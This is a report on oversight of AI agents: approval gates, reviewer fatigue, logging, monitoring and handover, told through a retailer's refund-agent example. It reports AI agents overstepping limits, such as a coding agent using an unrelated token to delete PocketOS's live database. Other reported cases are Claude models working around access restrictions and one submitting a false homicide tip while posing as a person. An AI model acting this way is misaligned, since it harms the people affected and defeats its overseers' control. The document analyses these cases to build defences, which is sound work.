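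Integrators can require approval without waiting for the platforms to change. The system that carries out the action can hold it and request approval directly, as Stripe does with refunds. The agent then doesn't need access to the place where the supervisor responds.

Oversight can also fail in agents that employees use directly. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not withdraw access to a folder within a session. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could not set any permission rules for the remote browser.

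Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that works the same way every time. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial products did better at this, with some exceptions.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article gives a figure of 97 per cent. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

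Anthropic also reports a direct test of whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

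The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own systems were at risk, so employees might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic reviewer. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and the setting alone probably does not explain such a low catch rate. According to the same article, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

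Code reviewers show a milder version of the same trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by coding agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, but the study had no direct measure of code quality.

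Letting people write the rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending and deleting. The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the third group than in the first. The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

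Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share passes 40 per cent by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. These users watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, which is reasonable when it is writing a draft but too late to prevent a deletion that takes a few seconds.

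### An estimate of reviewer overload

A simple formula shows how the gate and the reviewer combine:

bad actions that get through = N × b × (1 − g × c)

The number of bad actions that get through is N × b × (1 − g × c), where N is the number of actions, b is the share that are bad, g is the share of bad actions that the gate holds for review, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 0.1 per cent of them are bad, the gate holds 80 per cent of the bad ones, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those. Then 2,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.88, so about 0.9 bad actions get through each day, or some 320 a year.

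The 70 per cent catch rate is a generous assumption. The next table replaces it with the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment and keeps the other numbers the same. Those rates come from coding, so the table only shows how sensitive the result is to the catch rate.

| Reviewer | c | Bad actions that get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer | 0.89 | 0.58 |
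| Attentive person (assumed) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Tester early in a session | 0.17 | 1.73 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 1.92 |
| No review | 0 | 2.00 |

Even with a perfect reviewer, 0.4 bad actions a day get through, because the gate lets a fifth of all bad actions through without review. Holding more actions can make the result worse. If the gate holds all 2,000 and the catch rate falls to 5 per cent, 1.9 bad actions get through each day, more than twice as many as with the narrower gate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument with a model of reviewer fatigue, though it did not test human reviewers.

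Supervisors also have limited time. If the gate holds 400 actions a day and a supervisor needs two minutes to compare each with the order, the review takes more than 13 hours. At ten seconds each, it takes 67 minutes, but the supervisor has no time to open the orders.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long. It also recommends putting known errors into the approval stream to see whether reviewers catch them. The retailer could plant 20 false refund requests that can't pay out. If the supervisor catches 14, the estimate of c is 0.7, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 0.46 to 0.88. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long unbroken runs of approvals.

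The most direct way to reduce the approval load is to make more actions safe enough to run without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated workspace with limited access, cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent. This approach depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

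### A second agent as the reviewer

Finance departments have long used separation of duties, a rule that stops one person from both requesting and approving a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft guidance that applies the rule to agents by having one prepare a financial transaction and another validate it. The paper also quotes an objection that the rule works "because a human cannot approve their own request", whereas agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

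Two agents may also make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that models from one family share training data and therefore blind spots. If an agent and its checker each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, only 4 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20 per cent still get through. A second employee can also phone the customer, and is answerable for the approval in a way that software is not.

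A tired person can be a weak check on an agent, and an integrator can make a model reviewer partly independent of the agent it checks. Anthropic's automatic reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so text injected into an email can't reach it directly. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and missed six that a person had caught.

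An earlier version did less well, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Using a different or larger model as the checker does not guarantee better results. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compared agents limited only by permissions with agents that also had written rules and a checking model, Gemma-4-31B. The rules and checker together reduced high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which of six agents the researchers left out. They then repeated the test on two of the agents with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker. It blocked about half as many actions as Gemma,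 and serious errors did not fall. Gemma showed no clear leniency towards its own actions, although 48 scenarios were too few to rule it out.

A second agent is therefore a good filter if the company has tested it on the company's own cases. The retailer could let it refuse a refund or refer it to the supervisor. The second agent shouldn't count as one of the two people required to approve a payment, because anyone who controls or manipulates both agents could then supply both approvals.

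### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

Reports differ on the date of the incident. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote on 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), and the AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the incident on 25 April.

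The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found a login mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which retells Crane's post at length, reports that the agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

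Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume that held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the backups that PocketOS could see in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental offices had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

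On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Crane had been waiting for more than 30 hours when he wrote his post.

Railway then changed the interface. Its dashboard already let customers undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that both kinds of deletion can now be undone for 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

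The three accounts of the incident are not equally useful for every question.

| Account | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Crane's post | The agent's task, the token's purpose and the effect on customers | Whether Railway still held copies of the data |
| Railway's statements | The token's scope, the request, the deletion and the recovery | Why the agent chose to delete the volume |
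| The agent's "confession" | What the model wrote when Crane questioned it | What caused the deletion |

On Saturday, Crane reasonably believed that the recent backups were gone, but this turned out to be wrong. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway explains that it also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway's copies saved the data, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's help.

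Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. Railway accepts that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. It describes only one option as having granular permissions, a sign-in for outside applications. A project token would have limited where the agent could act, but Railway doesn't claim that it would have allowed domain changes while blocking deletions.

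The agent's statement attracted the most attention but is the weakest evidence of the three. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question about it. The guess may be the true explanation, but the model would have given a plausible explanation even if the true one were different.

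The statement is useful where someone can check it. It quotes a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. Taken literally, that rule did not cover a request to a hosting company. Even if it did, it was only an instruction, and nothing in Railway's system enforced it.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own work. Its account of building auto mode describes an agent that got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode blocks such a search because the user has not authorised the agent to use whatever credentials it finds.

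Crane called for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. This would have helped if the request had shown that the volume held live customer data. Someone who thought the agent was working in staging might well have approved a prompt that showed only the volume's identifier. Like the Kiro outage at AWS, the incident depended on permissions far wider than the task required.

### Limits that do not depend on a reviewer

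Railway's 48-hour undo period works even if nobody reads a prompt, but somebody has to notice the loss in time. PocketOS noticed almost immediately. If a company loses a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the period will have ended. The undo period should be longer than the longest time the system goes unwatched, and the agent's login should not have permission to shorten it or to permanently delete volumes before it ends.

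Some actions can't be undone. The retailer can't recall an email that contains another customer's address, and once a refund has reached a card, getting the money back depends on the customer. The retailer can delay such actions, though. If the agent's refunds go out in one batch at five each afternoon, a clerk who spots a mistake at three can still cancel it, but every customer waits a few hours longer.

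Backups protect against damage that nobody discovers until the undo period has passed, such as wrong prices that an agent has been writing into orders for a month. The login that can delete the original data must not have access to the backups. PocketOS's three-month-old copy shows that backups also need to be frequent. A company that copies its database every night loses at most a day's bookings. The company also needs to practise restoring the copy without the vendor's help.

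Separating test and live systems would have stopped the PocketOS deletion earlier. The company had a staging environment, but the agent working in it could reach a token for the live one. An agent that works on tests should run where no live credentials exist, and the live system should reject test tokens, because a staging environment gives no protection if one login opens both.

Spending caps limit the damage from bad actions that get past a reviewer. In the estimate above, 0.88 bad actions a day got through. If all of them were refunds and the payment system rejected any refund above $200, the average loss could not exceed $176 a day. As with the night agent, the payment system should also enforce a daily total, so that splitting a batch into small refunds does not evade the cap.

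Rate caps limit other actions in the same way, for example by allowing an agent to change no more than 20 customer records an hour. They don't prevent a single catastrophic action. PocketOS lost its database in one call, which a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed.

A cap that is too low brings back constant prompts. If the retailer refunds $3,000 on its busiest normal day, it could set the daily cap at $4,000 and have the agent stop there. The supervisor then gets one request to review an unusual day instead of dozens about ordinary refunds. A faulty batch of kettles could push genuine refunds past the cap, so the supervisor needs to be able to raise it, using a login the agent can't access.

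## Logs that let people reconstruct what an agent did

Undo periods and daily caps limit the damage from a wrong refund, but someone still has to find out what went wrong. Engineers can often reproduce a fault in an ordinary program by running it again on the same input. This works badly for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from four other countries, warns that an agent may act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the model or changes in the data around it. The company therefore depends on the records it made when the agent acted.

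### What one log entry contains

Suppose the complaint about the kettle ends in a $60 refund. The table gives a full log entry for the refund. For each field, the last column shows what nobody could establish if the retailer left out only that field.

| Field | Entry for the refund | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 | Whether the refund came before or after another event, such as a price change |
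| Agent and version | Refund agent, version 3.2 | Whether a recent change to the agent caused an error |
| Who or what started the task | Support clerk 118, complaint 7731 | Whether a clerk or a scheduled run asked for the work |
| Tool and inputs | "Issue refund", order 1042, $60 | What the agent requested, as opposed to what happened |
| Permission used | Token 88, limited to order 1042 and $60 | Why the payment system accepted the call, and which token to revoke |
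| Approval | Clerk 118, 10:41:50, for $60 | Whether a person agreed to this amount |
| Result | Paid, refund R-5120 | Whether any money left the company |
| Shared identifier | Task 5F20 | Which email and which order lookup led to the refund |

The fields are most useful in combination, because together they show what failed and therefore what to fix. Suppose the customer received $600 instead of $60. If the inputs contain $60, the fault is in the payment system. If the inputs contain $600 but the clerk approved $60, the call changed after approval. If the clerk approved $600, the gate worked and the clerk missed the error.

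The version should cover the model, its instructions and its list of tools, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The approval field should never be blank, because a blank could mean that the refund needed no approval, that someone bypassed the gate, or that the approval record was lost. When a refund needs no approval, the system should write "not required" and name the rule that applied.

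None of these fields shows why the model acted. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the model's own explanation afterwards is weak evidence. A record of what the model read before it acted is more useful, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. In the kettle example, the log could hold references to the customer's email and to the order as it stood that morning. If the email contained an injected instruction, an investigator could follow the reference and find it.

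The payment system should write the log entry for the refund, since it processes the refund and can record whether it went through. An agent's own summary might leave out a call or describe a failed one as a success.

### Joining the records of several systems

The complaint leaves records in the agent platform, the mail system, the order system and the payment system. Even if every record is accurate, the retailer may not be able to link them. Suppose the agent handles 12 complaints in the same minute through one shared service account. An investigator can match order lookups to refunds by order number, but the mail log has no order numbers, so the investigator can't tell which email led to which refund. The mail, order and payment logs also omit the clerk's name because the agent uses the shared account.

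The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of several agents that together approve a payment. When the payment is wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Surapani and colleagues likewise found that existing designs audit each component but not the whole workflow.

A shared identifier solves much of this. The complaint system creates it when the task starts, the program around the model sends it with every call, and each system writes it into its log. One search then returns the log entries for the email, the order lookup, the approval and the refund. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent's entries carry the same identifier. The model should not handle the identifier, because it could drop it or confuse two tasks.

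OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides such an identifier, called a trace ID. The project has also been writing conventions for AI agents, with standard names for details such as the agent, the tool and the conversation. These were still in development in 2025, so field names could change between versions. Engineers use traces to find slow or failing software and often keep only a sample to save money, but an audit log has to include every refund.

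### Actions that never reach the log

A shared identifier can link only the actions that systems record. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that tools may operate outside the boundary that a company monitors. If an agent runs a script that reads 300 customer records, the agent platform may log only a single call to "run script". The 300 reads are recorded only if the customer database logs them. Companies therefore need logs from the systems that hold the data as well as from the agent.

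Platform logs can also have faults. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents, that let Copilot read and summarise a file without recording it in the audit log. Zack Korman, the security researcher who publicised the fault, said that the omission could happen by accident and that Microsoft did not plan to notify customers. A missing entry in logs from before the fix therefore doesn't prove that Copilot never opened a file.

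Other records exist only if the customer turns them on. CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, records administrative changes by default, but customers have to enable and pay for records of many operations that read or use data. An agent works equally well without these records, so an integrator may not notice the gap until after an incident. Such gaps may be one reason only 49 per cent of respondents in the Illumio survey could see and audit every action.

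### Protecting the log

In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

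The retailer can do this by having the payment system send each entry to a separate log store, using a login the agent can't access. The log store accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones.

An administrator of the store might still be able to alter an entry. A chain of fingerprints makes such changes detectable:

f_n = H(entry_n, f_(n−1))

H is a hash function, which turns text into a short value that changes if the text changes. The fingerprint f_n depends on entry n and on the fingerprint before it. If someone changes entry 500 from $600 to $60, its fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting that fingerprint creates a mismatch at entry 501. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the retailer should copy the latest one each day to a system with different administrators.

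Comparing the number of logged actions with an outside record can reveal actions that nobody logged, which the chain can't. If the payment company's statement lists 412 refunds and the log contains 409, three are missing from the log.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A log can be complete and still go unread for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" in the area, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

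Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action: making sensitive form submissions, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

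| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The date of discovery comes from *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), which puts the notification on 8 October. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) puts it on 7 October, as does the police statement that Fortune reports.

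Philadelphia police called Anthropic's delay in "detecting and reporting" its model's fake murder tip unacceptable, and detection took up 72 of the 81 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the police as criticising Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, but Anthropic could not report a tip it didn't know about. The nine days it took to report the tip after finding it are also hard to justify.

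Anthropic kept transcripts of its tests, and the police found the tip in the website's records once they knew to look. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which protected the investigation but made it less likely that anyone would read the tip and question it. Even a careful reader would have had trouble recognising that a model wrote it, because the model had presented itself as a person with information.

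The order in which Anthropic reviewed its transcripts probably explains part of the delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, where Claude should have had no internet access. Anthropic later extended the review to tests that allowed access. Checking the most dangerous tests first was sensible, but it left the others unexamined for longer.

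The model's instructions were also incomplete. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions could have missed the tip.

### Noticing sooner

Agent logs can be too large for people to read in full. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a review of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents, so the difficulty was finding the relevant records.

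A company also cannot count on the affected organisation to raise the alarm. When Anthropic first disclosed such incidents in July, two of the three companies that Claude had entered had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

Software can search stored logs or check each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both. Automated monitors searched transcripts from recent tests. A classifier now checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. It is unclear whether the classifier would flag the police tip, because that test allowed internet access.

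Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next problem may look different. The company has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The retailer has far fewer records, but random checks would still find rare errors slowly. If a share p of refunds is wrong and a supervisor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong refund is:

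1 − (1 − p)^n

If one refund in 1,000 is wrong and a supervisor checks 50 a day, the chance that a day's checks include a wrong one is about 5 per cent. The supervisor would take about 20 days on average to find the first one, even if they recognised every error they saw.

Targeted alerts work faster. The retailer could flag any refund above the order's price, a second refund on the same order, or a task in which the agent reads orders that the complaint does not mention. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends prioritizing cases where an automatic control intervened or a human reviewer refused an action.

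*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The experts considered it a useful warning sign when an agent does far more than its task requires. They had less confidence in timing, such as activity at an inhuman pace, which is easy to mimic. Nobody has yet tested these indicators against confirmed cases of lost control. Even so, a refund agent that reads 300 orders to answer one complaint is worth an alert, whatever the cause.

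Alerts find only the problems someone anticipated, so the random sample is still worth keeping. Misuse can also look legitimate in the logs. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the log entries raise no suspicion because they carry the identity of a trusted agent. Comparing them with a second source, such as the contract the supplier signed, could expose the change.

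In the earlier estimate, bad refunds that got past the approval gate could cost the retailer an average of up to $176 a day. If nobody noticed for 72 days, that would come to $12,672.

### Sensitive data in logs

A log of everything the refund agent reads and writes would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, some of which mention illness or money trouble. It would also record each clerk's working day in detail. The order system may limit a clerk to 200 orders, but anyone who can open the full log can read about every order the agent has handled. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the prompts, company data and keys that accumulate in agent systems make those systems attractive to attackers.

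This is a good reason to log selectively. The entry for the kettle refund shows who asked for the refund, who approved it and what the payment system did, without recording any customer name, address or message text. It identifies the token by number instead of including the token itself. OpenTelemetry's 2025 conventions for AI similarly leave out the text of prompts and replies unless the integrator chooses to record it.

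An investigator who suspects prompt injection needs to read the email, so removing all the text would go too far. The retailer can leave the email in the mail system and log a reference to it, along with a fingerprint that shows whether anyone has changed the email since. Supervisors could then use the log every day without seeing any messages. Anyone opening a message would have to state a reason, and the log would record the access.

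Retention limits reduce how much data a thief or a curious employee can find, but they can also destroy evidence. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the one with the police tip 42 days before it discovered the incident. The retailer could keep message text for 90 days and log entries for longer, subject to any legal minimum, and suspend deletion for a task under investigation. If it becomes able to find errors within a week of their happening, it can safely delete the text much sooner.

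## Handover, ownership and changes after launch

An alert about a strange refund helps only if it reaches someone who knows what the agent should be doing and can stop it. The people who connected the agent usually know this best, but many of them work for another company and leave within weeks.

### Who connects agents, and what they are paid to finish

Consultancies used to do most of this work for large companies, but AI developers and cloud companies now compete for it. They send forward-deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation and build software alongside its staff. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes the role as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering, and credits the data company Palantir with shaping it.

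Four large technology companies announced deployment businesses within about two months in 2026. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a firm for mid-sized companies that lack the staff to build and run AI systems. OpenAI (2026) announced its Deployment Company a week later, with investors including the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. AWS and Microsoft announced theirs in the summer.

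| Business | Announced | Reported size | What customers can expect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's joint venture with investment firms | 4 May | Valued at $1.5 billion | Long-term support |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | More than $4 billion in initial investment | Systems that improve as new models and tools arrive |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | Staff who can run the system themselves |
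| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion and 6,000 experts | Continuous improvement |

The companies have published less about permissions and handover. OpenAI's Frontier platform offers agent identities that customers can limit to what each task requires. AWS promises to leave behind running systems, documentation, runbooks (written operating procedures) and trained employees, but it doesn't mention a list of the agent's permissions or a date when its own engineers lose access. Anthropic's announcement covers neither subject. The contracts may well be more detailed than the announcements.

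Job advertisements give some idea of what the engineers have to achieve. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* defines success as production adoption and measurable effects on the customer's work. OpenAI's *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* also makes the lead responsible for testing permissions, access boundaries and auditability as part of the delivery plan. Security is part of the job, but the listed measures of success are adoption, value to the customer and milestones.

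How a customer pays affects what gets finished. A consultancy that charges by the hour gets paid for narrowing an agent's permissions, but it has little reason to make itself unnecessary. AWS charges a fixed price based on outcomes, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). It therefore gains nothing by stretching out a project, but any extra day spent on permissions is at its own expense. Quartz (2026) reports that AWS's projects run for about 45 days with five or six engineers, and the AWS executive in charge calls speed the "currency" customers talk about.

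Suppose the retailer pays for an agent that answers 90 per cent of complaints within a day. An agent that can read all 50,000 orders meets this target as easily as one that can read only the order in the complaint. The retailer can make the narrower access part of the outcome it pays for, and hold back some of the fee until its own staff have checked what the agent can read.

An internal platform team may be judged on how many departments it serves, and an employee who builds an agent with a low-code tool mainly wants to get through their own work. Nobody pays that employee to maintain the agent after they change jobs. Slow reviews make this worse. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report, based on interviews with 154 executives, which found that some companies took a month to approve a two-week experiment and some teams stopped asking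 for permission. An agent that nobody submits for review is unlikely to get a proper handover.

It is unclear how often integrators leave excess access behind. Announcements show what firms promise, job advertisements show whom they want to hire, and the AWS interviews record executives' impressions. None of these sources gives the share of projects in which an engineer's login still worked a month after the engineer left.

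### From first access to first fault

The following case is invented, but each step is ordinary. The retailer hires a consultancy for 45 days to connect its refund agent.

1. On day 1, the engineers don't yet know which operations the agent will need. The retailer gives them administrator logins for the mail, order and payment systems.
2. On day 15, five clerks start a pilot. An engineer sits with them and corrects odd refunds within minutes, so the pilot tests the agent and the engineer together.
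3. On day 35, the agent goes live. It still uses a payment token that an engineer created under their own login, because replacing the token could delay the launch.
4. On day 45, the engineers leave. If the retailer closes the engineer's login and the token stops working with it, the agent stops too. If the retailer keeps the login open to be safe, someone who no longer works there can still issue refunds.
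5. On day 60, a Saturday, the agent pays several refunds twice. The clerk who notices doesn't know whom to call, the support manager can't revoke the token, and the consultancy's duty to help ended with the contract.

The retailer could have avoided the choice on day 45 by giving the agent its own identity from the start and giving the engineers access that expires. Microsoft offers a similar arrangement called customer lockbox, in which its support engineers get restricted, temporary access only after the customer's administrator approves it. An expiry date matters even when the integrator promises to leave, because one project often leads to another. Constellation Research reports that AWS's engineers are likely to stay with customers for further work.

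The research firm Gartner advises companies to agree on exit terms before they sign a contract. It says the contract should cover deliverables, knowledge transfer, intellectual property and each side's duties when the project ends (Gibson, 2026, *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe*). Gartner also says companies should carry out the exit plan on schedule rather than extend the project because their own staff are not ready. This keeps costs down, but it could leave an agent running with nobody competent in charge. It would be safer to keep the agent in its pilot until the retailer's staff can run it.

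They can show this by working through the handover list while the engineers are still there to help.

| What passes across | For the refund agent | Test before the engineers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of tools, tokens and connectors | Three tokens, who issued them and where the agent stores them | Staff replace one token without help |
| Reason for each permission | "Read order: to compare the claim with the purchase" | Staff remove any permission that has no reason and see what fails |
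| Approval rules | A supervisor approves refunds above $200 | Staff request a refund of $201 |
| Named owner and deputy | The support manager and a senior clerk | An alert goes out on a Saturday |
| The way to stop the agent | Where to revoke each token, and who may do so | Staff stop the agent and time it |
| Test cases | 50 past complaints with the correct outcomes | Staff run them and judge the results |

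The reason for a permission is the easiest thing to lose in a handover, because the settings show that the permission exists but not why someone added it. A year later, an administrator might find that the agent can change delivery addresses. The permission may be left over from a test, or the agent may need it to send replacements. If the administrator can't tell which, they will probably leave it alone.

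The inventory also has to cover anything the integrator brought in. AWS engineers use AI agents to build the customer's system, and CIO Dive reports that agents remain in place to help the customer after the engineers leave. These agents need an owner and a list of permissions as much as the refund agent does.

Gartner predicts that by 2028, 70 per cent of enterprises will abandon agents built by vendors' embedded engineers, because costs soar and the companies can't develop the systems on their own. In *Forward-deployed engineering handover*, Mizan (2026) argues that both causes look like failures of handover, and proposes a 12-item test for customers to run before the vendor leaves. Mizan founded an engineering firm and Gartner sells advice, so both have an interest in the problem, and neither account gives data to support the forecast. If the forecast is even roughly right, abandoning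 these agents is a security risk as well as a waste of money, because companies may stop using them without revoking their tokens.

### How a safe setup becomes unsafe

Even a complete handover describes the agent only as it was that day. Suppose the retailer's staff pass every test and the agent goes live in January with ten experienced clerks. The payment system holds refunds above $200 for a supervisor. Each week, the support manager compares a sample of complaints with what the customers received.

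In March, the loyalty team adds a tool for issuing store credit. The loyalty system has its own $200 limit, and the model offers a customer either a refund or credit.

In May, the vendor replaces the model with a better one. The retailer reruns its 50 test complaints, and the new model passes them all. The tests date from January, so none involves store credit.

In July, 50 more clerks start using the agent. The first ten knew that a customer should get a refund or a credit, but never both. The new clerks assume the agent applies this rule.

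In September, the support manager takes a job elsewhere and the weekly comparison stops.

In October, a customer reports a broken coffee machine that cost $190. The agent refunds $190 and adds $190 in store credit to make up for the trouble. Each amount is within the limit set in its own system, so both go through. The customer receives $380, which would have needed a supervisor's approval as a single refund. If the agent does this five times a day with an average credit of $80, the retailer loses $400 a day, or $12,000 in 30 days.

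No one was careless. The loyalty team set a limit, the retailer tested the new model, and the new clerks used the agent as intended. But the January review was based on one way of paying customers, a model that chose between its options, clerks who knew the rule, and a manager who checked. Each change removed one of these conditions, and no one went back to the review. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, told TechNadu that an agent's access is "assembled quietly" through its tools, knowledge and identity rather than in one obvious step.

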